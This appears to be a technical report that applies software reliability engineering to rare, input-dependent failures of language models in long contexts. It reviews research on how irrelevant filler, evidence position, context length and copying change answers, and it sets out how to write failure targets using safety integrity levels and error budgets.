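# Managing rare, input-dependent failures of language models in long-context use

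## What a rare, input-dependent failure is

A rare, input-dependent failure is a wrong result that a system produces on a small share of its inputs, where errors are much more likely than on the rest. Ordinary software has such failures. For example, a flight-control program may miscalculate for one unusual combination of sensor readings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have them too. A model might answer 99 in 100 questions about uploaded contracts correctly but misread nearly every contract with a certain kind of amendment. These errors would barely lower its average score because few of the contracts have that kind of amendment.

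Engineers who build software for aircraft, reactors and telephone exchanges have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, and their field, software reliability engineering, supplies most of the vocabulary and mathematics. Parts of both fit language models poorly, because nobody can trace a failure to a faulty line of code and the same input can give different outputs on different runs.

### Tokens and long contexts

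Language models process text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or about three-quarters of a word.

The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the user's question, the operator's standing instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the results of tools such as web search. The context window is the maximum size of the context, and the answer also counts toward this limit, according to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. A conversation steadily fills the window because each request includes the previous turns. For example, a user's third question about a lease is sent with the lease, the first two questions and both answers. In this report, a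 long context runs from about ten thousand tokens to a million or more.

Context windows have grown quickly. According to Google Cloud's *Long context*, most models of a few years ago could process only 8,000 tokens at a time. Leading models now usually have a window of a million tokens, which the same page equates with 50,000 lines of code or eight average-length English novels. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists that figure for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

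Developers fill these windows because the older workarounds lose information. With a small window, a product had to drop old messages, replace them with summaries, or search the documents and pass on only the passages that looked relevant. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes a customer whose code-review agent could not fit large changes into 200,000 tokens, so it worked through them in chunks and lost track of how one file depended on another. Another customer describes an in-house lawyer loading five rounds of a 100-page partnership agreement into one session to follow the whole negotiation. Anthropic, which sells the models, chose these testimonials, so they are better evidence of why people want long contexts than of how well long contexts work. Google Cloud now advises starting by putting everything in the window, while Anthropic's documentation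 warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a production deployment in which the median request from AI agents had 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and produced 200 to 500 output tokens. Inputs vary more in mixed traffic, where *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports lengths from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a heavy tail of very long ones.

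Inputs of this size cannot be tested exhaustively. Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that even for far smaller inputs, the possible combinations outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude, and that an input that fails may differ from one that works by a single bit among thousands.

### Faults, failures and failure regions

A fault is a defect in the system. A failure is a wrong result that the user receives when an input triggers the fault. Suppose a billing program divides by the number of days in the billing period. The fault exists from the day someone writes that line, but it lies dormant until a customer opens and closes an account on the same day. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as a wrong internal state that comes between a fault and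 a failure. Many errors disappear inside the system without reaching the user.

They define a fault loosely, as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This definition suits language models because an engineer can often only guess whether a wrong answer was caused by something in the model's billions of numerical weights or by the surrounding software that trimmed a document before the model received it.

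Calling an output a failure also requires a standard of correctness, which a request such as "summarise this contract" hardly provides. Even a written specification may not settle the matter, since Avižienis and colleagues count a service that meets its specification as failed if the specification described the task badly. In practice, a grader has to judge each output, and the grader may be a person, a program or another model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), for instance, used a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, to grade every response in its experiments. Graders make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into every failure rate calculated from their judgments.

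The inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together. Paul Ammann and John Knight named these clusters failure regions in a paper appended to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). They took programs that processed radar tracks, varied two inputs across a fine grid while holding the others fixed, and marked each point where the program gave a wrong answer. The marks formed patches with no correct answers inside, at least at the grid's resolution. The patches varied so much in size that a grid step of 0.2 was enough to map one, while another needed a step of one millionth.

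Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, found the same pattern in two versions of a reactor-shutdown program, where all 30 defects he plotted filled connected regions, many of them angular and elongated. He attributes this to typical mistakes, such as a misplaced boundary between two kinds of calculation, which cause failures across a whole range of neighbouring values. He acknowledges that the programs were simple and that many of the faults were large, of the sort developers catch before release.

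*Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) defines a failure region exactly for conventional code, as the set of all inputs that one fault maps to a failure, and derives the region from the source code. This approach doesn't carry over to language models, because there is no faulty line to start from and no obvious way to measure the distance between two contracts. For a language model, a failure region has to be defined more loosely, as a set of similar inputs on which the system fails often. Similar inputs might share a template, a language, or the position of the deciding clause in a long file.

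How much harm a region does depends on how often real inputs land in it. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in real use. Musa and Ackerman treat each arriving input as a random selection and define the profile as the list of inputs with their relative frequencies. In a training example for a telephone product from Musa (1999), the first entries are answered voice calls to a customer without a pager (probability 0.18), unanswered voice calls to such a customer (0.17) and fax calls (0.15), and the probabilities of all the entries add up to 1.

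The failure probability per request, p, is the chance that one request drawn from this profile ends in a failure. If 2% of requests fall in a region where the system fails half the time, that region adds one percentage point to p. If the same product is used at a law firm where 20% of requests fall in that region, the region adds ten points. Bishop warns that where the profile lies close to a failure region, even a small shift can change the failure rate greatly. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) concludes that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that one user's experience of the same software may differ widely from another's.

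### Why unchanging software has a failure rate

Software can have a failure rate even though a program is either correct or not, and its faults are present from the start rather than developing through wear, as a bearing's do. Butler and Finelli explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The program is fixed, but its inputs arrive at random. Each input gives a right or a wrong answer, so failures occur at random even though nothing inside the program is random.

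According to Littlewood, a program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when an input of that kind will next turn up, and the wait can be very long. He cites data on large IBM systems in which, for each of nine products, about a third of the faults would each surface about once in 5,000 years. If that means 5,000 years on one machine, a vendor with 5,000 machines in the field should expect each such fault to surface about once a year.

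The arithmetic is short. If a request fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If requests are independent of one another, n of them in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

P(at least one failure in n requests) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small and n is large, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−np).

If p is one in a million and n is a million requests, which a popular product may handle in a day, then np = 1, so the expected number of failures is one. The chance of no failure is about e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. Roughly 37% of such days have exactly one failure and 26% have two or more. The chance of at least one failure is 9.5% at 100,000 requests and 99.995% at ten million. Butler and Finelli built on the same formula to show that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates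 in a practical amount of time.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that each request is a fresh draw. Butler and Finelli acknowledge the first assumption and add that a changing p would make the analysis even harder. Bishop's experiments bear on the second. The gaps between failures matched a constant rate when he fed his programs unrelated random inputs. But when each input differed only slightly from the one before, as in most real control systems, failures clustered, and the chance of another failure fell the longer the program had run without one.

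Long conversations and agent sessions probably resemble Bishop's second case, since each request repeats most of the text of the last. Coding agents split a full response into about eight tool-call steps on average, according to *TraceLab* (2026), and those steps share nearly all their context. For traffic clustered this way, n × p still gives the expected number of failures, but the formula will tend to overstate the chance of seeing any failure, and a session that fails once is likely to fail several times.

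### Two systems that are both 99% accurate

With a conventional program, the only random element is which input it receives. Language models usually add another, because they pick each token at random from a set of weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question may therefore get different answers. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues treat each question as having its own unknown probability of being answered correctly. They estimate that probability by asking the question repeatedly, 20 times at temperature 1.0 in their baseline condition.

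Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. The overall failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the operational profile, and very different patterns of f(x) can give the same average. At one extreme, System A fails 1% of the time on every input. At the other, System B always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability on a given input, f(x) | 0.01 everywhere | 1 on 1% of inputs, 0 elsewhere |
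| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that two tries on the same input both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that three tries all fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 here. It is the sum of the average of f(x)(1 − f(x)), which comes from sampling the output, and the variance of f(x) across inputs, which comes from the draw of the input. All of the variance comes from sampling the output in A and from the draw of the input in B.

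A benchmark that asks each question once cannot distinguish system A from system B, because each makes about ten errors on 1,000 questions drawn from the profile. If we run the same questions again, A makes about ten errors on mostly different questions, while B fails on exactly the ones it failed before.

Retrying fixes A if a check can recognise a bad answer and trigger another attempt. Without a check, taking the majority of three answers still cuts A's failure rate from 1% to about 0.03%, if each answer is simply right or wrong. Neither method helps with B, which returns the same failure however often the user asks. Older software had both kinds of fault. Ammann and Knight cite Jim Gray's "Heisenbugs", faults in a commercial system that sometimes vanished when the same input was run again because events inside the machine occurred in a different order. Repeating the same input was useless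 against the solid failure regions in their own programs, so they proposed altering it slightly in the hope of moving it out of the region. In their model, the chance that the first run and n retries all fail is p times the average of Q^n, where Q is the probability that an altered input also fails. If Q is close to 1, extra attempts reduce that chance by almost nothing.

Real language models fall between A and B. They answer some questions correctly about half the time, others almost always, and a few almost never. Setting the temperature to zero in principle gives each input one fixed outcome, so the only remaining randomness is in which input the model receives. It does not remove the questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

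The systems also differ in which customers they harm. Suppose 1,000 customers each send 100 requests, and each customer always sends the same kind of document, as a landlord with one standard lease would. Both systems produce about 1,000 failures, so a dashboard of total errors would show about the same figure for each. With System A, about 63% of customers see at least one failure, and hardly anyone sees more than four or five. If System B's failure region is one type of lease that only ten customers use, those ten get a wrong answer every time and the other 990 never do.

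## How long contexts cause failures that averages hide

Irrelevant text in the context can change whether a language model answers a question correctly, even if its average score hardly moves. Zhang and colleagues showed this in July 2026 by putting meaningless text in front of benchmark questions. Some questions became harder for a model and others became easier, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. In the notation introduced above, f(x) rose on some inputs and fell on others, while p stayed about the same.

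### The pseudo-word experiment

The researchers wanted filler that could neither help nor mislead the model. They generated random strings of three to eight lowercase letters, such as "grfogdm" and "wzkco", discarded any that appear noticeably often in English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. The model received one of these contexts, followed by the question.

The questions came from four datasets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). GPQA-Diamond supplied 190 questions and the others 500 each. Eight models answered every question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. The researchers turned off the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer,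 or set it to the lowest level if it couldn't be turned off.

Let s_i0 be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without filler, and s_ij the probability with filler j. With M fillers, the change on question i is

Δ_i = (1/M) × (s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_iM) − s_i0

A negative Δ_i means that the filler hurt. Zhang and colleagues built two measures from these changes. Instability is the average size of the change over all N questions, regardless of direction:

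Instability = (1/N) × (|Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + … + |Δ_N|)

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the questions that the filler harmed most. Sort the changes from lowest to highest, take the lowest K% (m questions, rounding up), and reverse the sign:

Worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (sum of the m lowest values of Δ_i)

The study used K = 10. With only five questions, K = 20 picks out the single worst one:

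| Question | Correct without filler | Correct with filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35% | −60 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| 5 | 15% | 55% | +40 |
| Average | 68% | 68% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 68% in both conditions. Instability is (60 + 10 + 0 + 30 + 40) / 5 = 28 points, and worst-tail degradation is 60 points. A user who asks question 1 does not benefit from the improvement on question 5.

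Δ_i averages over ten fillers, so it misses some sensitivity. If one filler makes the answer to a question worse and another makes it better, the two effects cancel and neither measure reflects them.

Chance, by contrast, inflates both measures. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two batches of 20 answers will typically differ by about 13 points through luck alone. Every such gap adds to instability, and the worst 10% will include the unluckiest questions. To estimate this noise, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments in which both batches came from the no-filler answers, then subtracted the average result from the real one. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, the observed worst-tail degradation was 28.9 points and the noise was 16.8, which leaves 12.2 (calculated before rounding).

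This correction probably removes a little too much, because luck and real changes partly offset each other, so their combined effect is usually smaller than their sum. The paper also reports a second method, which uses half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure their losses. This method gives a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, including 15.6 points for gpt-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond. Both methods give rough estimates. The worst 10% of GPQA-Diamond is only 19 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 15.6-point figure runs from 6.9 to 24.4.

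### Small average changes, large losses in the tail

On GPQA-Diamond, the corrected results were as follows, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without filler | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
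| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

gpt-5.5 was the steadiest model across the four datasets among those with reasoning off. Its average never moved by more than 0.9 points, yet its worst-tail degradation reached 12.2. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth of questions. That tenth alone would pull the average down by about 5.3 points, so gains elsewhere must have made up more than two of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 8.5 points on average while its worst tenth lost 21.5, so a team that looked only at the average might have concluded that the filler was good for it.

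Degradation can also be low because a model's accuracy was already low. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 has a worst-tail degradation of 5.4 points, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with.

The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together account for 88.3% of the total change. For gpt-5.4, most of the new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes, while nearly all of those on SimpleQA were false facts. In one case, the model had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without filler, it first chose 19, then worked through the sum, got 20 and corrected itself. With filler, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer.

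### Each model fails on different questions

Zhang and colleagues found that filler does not disturb the same questions in every model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. On MMLU-Pro, they also compared two models by the tenth of questions that degraded most in each. The overlap was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance would give about 0.05.

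Measurement noise doesn't explain the low correlation between models. When a single model's MMLU-Pro answers were split into halves, the changes measured on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have measured at least 0.22. Each model therefore has its own stable set of fragile questions, and a second model may correctly answer questions that the first gets wrong.

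Little about a question predicts whether it belongs to that set. Ambiguous wording was unrelated to the changes. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without filler (a rank correlation of 0.21), but this uncertainty didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

The length of the filler also matters. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to produce measurable instability. For gpt-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, whereas for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. For gpt-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those at 10,000. The questions that fail with a short context therefore do not reliably predict which ones will fail with a long one.

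More reasoning prevents some of these failures. Raising gpt-5.4's reasoning setting from off to low sharply reduced both measures and brought the model close to gpt-5.5. Going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further in either model. At the high setting, most of gpt-5.4's calculation errors disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Reasoning can catch calculation errors more easily than misremembered facts. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA.

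Training can make the problem worse. The researchers followed OLMo-3-7B through training, using the saved copies its developers publish from each stage. Instability emerged while the model was first learning from text. It rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example answers, and again when they trained it on preferences between answers. Worst-tail degradation also rose between the base model and the finished assistant in two other families, from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for gemma-4-12B. Gemma's rise may partly reflect a 20-point gain in accuracy, which gave it more correct answers to lose, but Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. In gemma, the changes on individual questions before and after this training had a correlation of 0.01, so an upgrade can move the failures to different questions.

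### Evidence in the middle of the context

The best-known explanation for long-context failures is that models overlook material in the middle. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at worst it fell below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

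This pattern, seen in models from 2023, soon became less regular. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the beginning. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 planted facts wherever they were, even with its context window nearly full.

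By October 2026 the effect of position was small in large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the 20-document test on eight newer models. For the four largest, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the gap between the best and worst positions was two to three points in English. For three of those four, it was about six points in Arabic. A faint U-shape remained, and reasoning flattened it further.

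The old and new gaps aren't quite comparable, because Li and colleagues filled the context with randomly chosen documents, while Liu and colleagues used the passages a search system ranked as most relevant to the question. Those passages are more likely to mislead the model. The newer gap is also an average over 500 questions per language, so gains on some questions could cancel losses on others.

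Researchers disagree about what causes the U-shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the network's architecture, so it would exist before any training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, traces it to training tasks that reward recalling early and recent text. Neither theory explains the pseudo-word results, where the complete question comes at the end and the filler contains nothing the model needs to find.

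### Length without distraction

A model might also find all the evidence and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by splitting short problems into evidence and question and inserting filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the set was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

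They then removed the distraction in steps. Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the losses, but they remained substantial. When they moved the spaces to the front, so that evidence and question stood together at the end, performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could use only the words in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question differed. At 30,000 masked tokens, both models lost at least 7.9 points on all four tasks, and Llama lost 50 points on the coding task.

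The masking test is strong evidence that distance alone hurt performance in these two models, but they are small and date from 2024. The three commercial models in the study mostly lost less performance with blank spaces, and Gemini 2.0 gained six to nine points on school mathematics. Du and colleagues link the losses to a bias in the positions that models encounter during training. If so, better training could fix the problem.

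Later work attributes more of the loss to content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that in long-context retrieval, most of the loss that grows with length comes from statements that compete with the right one. This finding and that of Du and colleagues can both be true, because Du and colleagues' tasks require a calculation or a judgment after the evidence has been found, and pure retrieval doesn't. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) reexamined published results that seem to show a steep decline with length, and concluded that the decline depended mainly on features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine. The results in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) fit this view. On inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, leading models did well on several of its easier tasks, but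 their performance dropped sharply as the tasks got harder.

In contract review, this suggests that a long agreement with one clear termination clause is easier for a model than a shorter one with three conflicting amendments. Long distances also can't fully explain the pseudo-word results, because ten tokens were enough to change some answers.

### Reasoning that stops early

Irrelevant context can also make a model reason less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before the problem. With the extract, Qwen3.5-27B produced 43% fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning shrank by 51% and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In a follow-up with 30 of the problems, the losses were mostly on problems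 of medium and high difficulty.

Most of the missing text was checking that normally follows a first answer. In another model, Qwen3-32B, irrelevant text at the start of the context made the first candidate answer come only 12.4% sooner, but shortened the reasoning after it by 36.1%. To test whether the context itself was responsible, the researchers took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without irrelevant text in front. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" also became rarer when the irrelevant text was present. Since the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the added text must have caused the difference.

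Shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers. The study's largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on GPQA-Diamond after an earlier conversation turn, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Restoring the length also doesn't fully restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples with irrelevant context until its reasoning was almost as long with the filler as without. It still scored 93.8% with 32,000 tokens of filler, compared with 96.1% without. When they forced Gemma 4 31B to check its work again, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context, and to 71.8% with the plays removed. The filler seems to make the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

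This mechanism explains little of what Zhang and colleagues saw. They ran most of their tests with reasoning off. When they set it to high, gpt-5.4 wrote slightly more reasoning with filler than without (536 tokens versus 486), but still did much worse on some questions.

### Copying from the context

Models tend to repeat what they have just read. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Once a token has appeared in the context, the model gives it a higher probability of coming next, even if it has nothing to do with the question. For example, putting the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a likelier answer. Irrelevant words like this usually start with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and appearing in the context can multiply that probability by 10 to 100. False statements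 in the context have a stronger effect than true ones.

Niu and colleagues traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they switched those heads off, the output came close to what the model produces without the distracting context.

Larger models resist some kinds of copying better than others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that, in one older model family, the boost from a false statement fell to about a quarter as models grew, while the boost from a random word more than doubled. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences on 26 models. Larger models were less prone to repeat a sentence, but the sentence influenced other possible answers more.

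Copying is a plausible cause of failure when a context contains a wrong answer that looks right, such as last year's interest rate. It doesn't explain the pseudo-word results well, because the filler shares almost no words with the questions or answers and so contains few wrong answers to copy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying alone can't account for the changes.

### The unexplained part, and real documents

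None of these mechanisms predicts which questions a given model will get wrong because of irrelevant text, or which it will answer better. Most of them explain only losses. An exception comes from *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), which found that long runs of meaningless tokens can improve reasoning. It proposes that these tokens shift the model's internal signals for the meaningful words, helping it use key information better. Such a shift might help on some questions and hurt on others, which would fit the two-sided pattern, but this is conjecture. Rodionov and colleagues also say they have no explanation for what happens inside the model when context shortens its reasoning.

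To check whether their results depended on using nonsense words as filler, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-5.4 with three other kinds: randomly chosen real tokens, randomly chosen webpages, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset. All three produced instability and worst-tail degradation. The conversation produced the most instability on both datasets tested, perhaps because it looks most like the task. Nonsense words produced the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA.

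Different kinds of filler affected partly overlapping sets of questions. The average correlation between the changes they caused was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, though sampling noise lowers both figures. In a smaller test on OLMo-3-7B, the researchers avoided that noise by reading the model's probabilities directly, and the correlation was 0.70. A test with artificial filler can therefore find some of the questions that will fail with webpages, but it will miss others.

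Going from webpages to a working product is a larger step. The exam questions were self-contained, so the model could have ignored everything before them. But a lawyer's question about a partnership agreement can be answered only from the agreement. The model has to find the right clause and combine it with others, which adds the risks from position, distance and competing statements. An earlier draft of the same agreement also often contradicts the right answer, which none of the four kinds of filler was designed to do. However, products often run with reasoning on, which should reduce the instability.

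## Setting a failure target and choosing what to measure

A testable target specifies what counts as a failure, how serious each kind is, which inputs the target covers, how often failures may occur, and how confident the developer must be that the true rate is within the limit. A target such as "reliable on long documents" can't be tested, because two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model met it.

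The running example here is an invented service that reads 10,000 contracts a day and answers one question about each:

| Contract length | Contracts per day | Failure rate | Failures per day | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9.0 | 61% |
| Medium | 900 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 18% |
| Very long | 100 | 3% | 3.0 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.147% | 14.7 | |

The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 3% = 0.147%. It is close to the rate for short contracts because nine in ten contracts are short. Very long contracts make up 1% of the traffic but account for about 20% of the failures.

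### Writing the target

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The definition should cover the system's conduct as well as its answer. For example, an agent might summarise a contract correctly after opening a file it had no permission to read.

Anyone setting a failure target must also decide how to count refusals. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. By that rule, the contract service could have no failures on very long contracts if it declined them all, so its target also needs a limit on refusals.

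The more severe a failure is, the rarer it has to be. Aviation authorities sort failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to the survey of safety-critical industries in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

Dividing the number of failures users can tolerate by the number of uses gives a tolerable failure rate. Suppose the contract service's customers could tolerate one severe misreading a year. The service reads 3.65 million contracts a year, so the limit is one in 3.65 million. If lawyers check every answer and catch nine in ten severe misreadings, the model may make ten times as many, or one in 365,000. Someone would then have to measure what share the lawyers actually catch.

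A failure target must specify the inputs it covers, because the failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Records of normal use don't contain that combination, so a new customer whose data occasionally includes it will see failures that couldn't be predicted from the records.

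Ladkin and Littlewood cite 95% and 99% as typical confidence levels but do not endorse them for every case. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate exceeds the limit should pass the test at most one time in 20. Stricter limits and higher confidence both require more tests.

A target for the contract service might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure | The answer gives a date, sum or obligation that the contract does not support, or omits a clause the user asked about |
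| Severity | Severe if the error could change a legal or financial decision, otherwise minor |
| Inputs | Commercial contracts in English that fit in the context window, in the mix the service receives |
| Rate | At most 0.2% of all requests and 1% in each length band; severe failures at most 1 in 365,000; refusals at most 2% in each band |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit |

At 0.147%, the service is within the overall limit. It exceeds the limit for very long contracts, where it fails 3% of the time.

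Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet apply to general-purpose agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, agents encounter websites and tools that nobody listed in advance, and their operating conditions keep changing. A service with one narrow job avoids much of this difficulty because its owner can define the failures and reject inputs outside a stated range.

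### Integrity levels in safety standards

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as cooling a chemical reactor when it overheats. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of requirement in it: what the safety function must do, and how probable it must be that the function does it. A risk assessment can supply the second. The standard groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

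| Level | Rarely used function: probability of failure each time it is needed | Frequently or continuously used function: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

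The two columns rate the contract service very differently. Its failure rate of 0.147% per request falls in the SIL 2 band for a rarely used function. But at 10,000 requests a day, the service is in constant use and fails about 0.6 times an hour. If all those failures were dangerous, the rate would be about 60,000 times the most lenient hourly limit.

Software takes on the level of the safety function it helps to perform. The standard recommends development methods for each level but does not require anyone to show that the software itself meets the corresponding failure limit. The software company itemis writes in its glossary that the numbers apply to random hardware failures, and that probabilities are not meaningful for software faults. Ladkin and Littlewood argue instead that software inherits a failure limit along with its level, and that developers should routinely demonstrate that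 their software meets it, though they know of very few who have. Their position suits language models better. No known training method guarantees correct answers, so developers have to rely heavily on measured failure rates.

The current edition of the standard dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists a third edition as still in development, with the final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies its scope with respect to AI, but its AI requirements cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. It is therefore unlikely to explain how to show that a language model meets a given level.

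### Error budgets in online services

An error budget is the amount of failure that a service may have in a given period. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99%, which may fail 250 requests a day. Google usually sets targets by the quarter. With a target of 99.999%, a problem that makes 0.0002% of a quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of the budget. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new versions. If failures use it up, releases stop and engineers work on making the service more reliable.

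Google also tries not to exceed its targets by much, because extra reliability costs money and slows down new features. In its example, a service earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900 more, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. The calculation assumes that all requests are equally valuable, but in contract review, the longest agreements may well be the most valuable.

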